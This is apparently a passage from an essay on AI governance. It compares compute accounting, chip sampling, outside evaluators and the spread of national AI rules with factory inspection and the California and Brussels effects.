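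The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on 9 November, is also easy to keep. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that signatories committed to outside testing "where appropriate" and to sharing warnings about serious incidents, with no deadlines or common limits on risk. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not.

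### Who would do the factory inspector's work

Factory inspectors could check a mill's hours against a public clock. The nearest equivalent to those hours in AI may be the computing power used to train a model. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. Developers would keep records of each training run, and inspectors would check that the snapshots matched them.

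Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. Suppose a developer declares 100,000 chips and secretly uses 1 percent of them for forbidden training. An inspector who examines 300 at random has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one misused chip (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). But this works only for chips the inspector knows about, so governments would also have to track sales and look for undeclared data centres. A fixed limit on computing power would also become less strict every year, because better training methods let developers do more with the same chips.

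Checking whether a model is safe requires people inside the company, because counting chips can't show it. In September 2026 Anthropic promised outside evaluators the same access as its employees, with desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish what they found, and OpenAI said it would do the same. The right to publish matters, as it did for the factory inspectors, but the evaluators can't prosecute anyone. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to Amodei's comparison of such evaluators to bank regulators, because banks obey their regulators under threat of serious government penalties. The problem is worse between countries, because each would have to admit the other's inspectors to data centres that may also do military work.

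### Exporting a rule through a large market

A large market's rules sometimes spread to companies elsewhere. David Vogel called this the "California effect" in *Trading Up* (1995), after the state's strict limits on car exhaust, which other states copied. Anu Bradford uses "Brussels effect" for cases where companies apply European rules worldwide, even if no other government adopts them. She expects this when the market is too big to abandon and making one product for everyone is cheaper than making several.

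Rules that require publication spread easily in this way. Anyone can read a framework that a developer publishes for California, and a safety test for Europe covers the same model that Americans use. New York also changed its law to resemble California's, but this weakened the law by removing its ban on releasing dangerous models.

A duty to hold back a model is much easier to confine to one market. If a developer earns a fifth of its revenue in Europe and European law requires it to delay a model by a month, delaying only there loses a fifth of the sales that delaying everywhere would. In 2024 Meta withheld a new model from the EU, citing unpredictable regulation, and released it elsewhere. But a delay only in Europe would do little to protect Europeans from a cyberattack that could start in any country. Blocking a foreign product has similar limits. Italy's privacy regulator blocked the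 Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in January 2025, but Italians could still download the underlying model.

Governments can also weaken a rule before it spreads. In July 2026 the EU postponed its AI Act's duties for "high-risk" uses, such as hiring, until December 2027 at the earliest, but not its duties for frontier models. In the United States, a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). It would also require audits by licensed organisations, with a penalty of $1 million per violation (Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*). A national rule would stop developers from playing states against one another, as cotton mills did before 1938, but would also stop a state from adopting a stricter rule that others might copy.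 In July the two representatives introduced the draft's provisions on audits and transparency reports as a separate bill.
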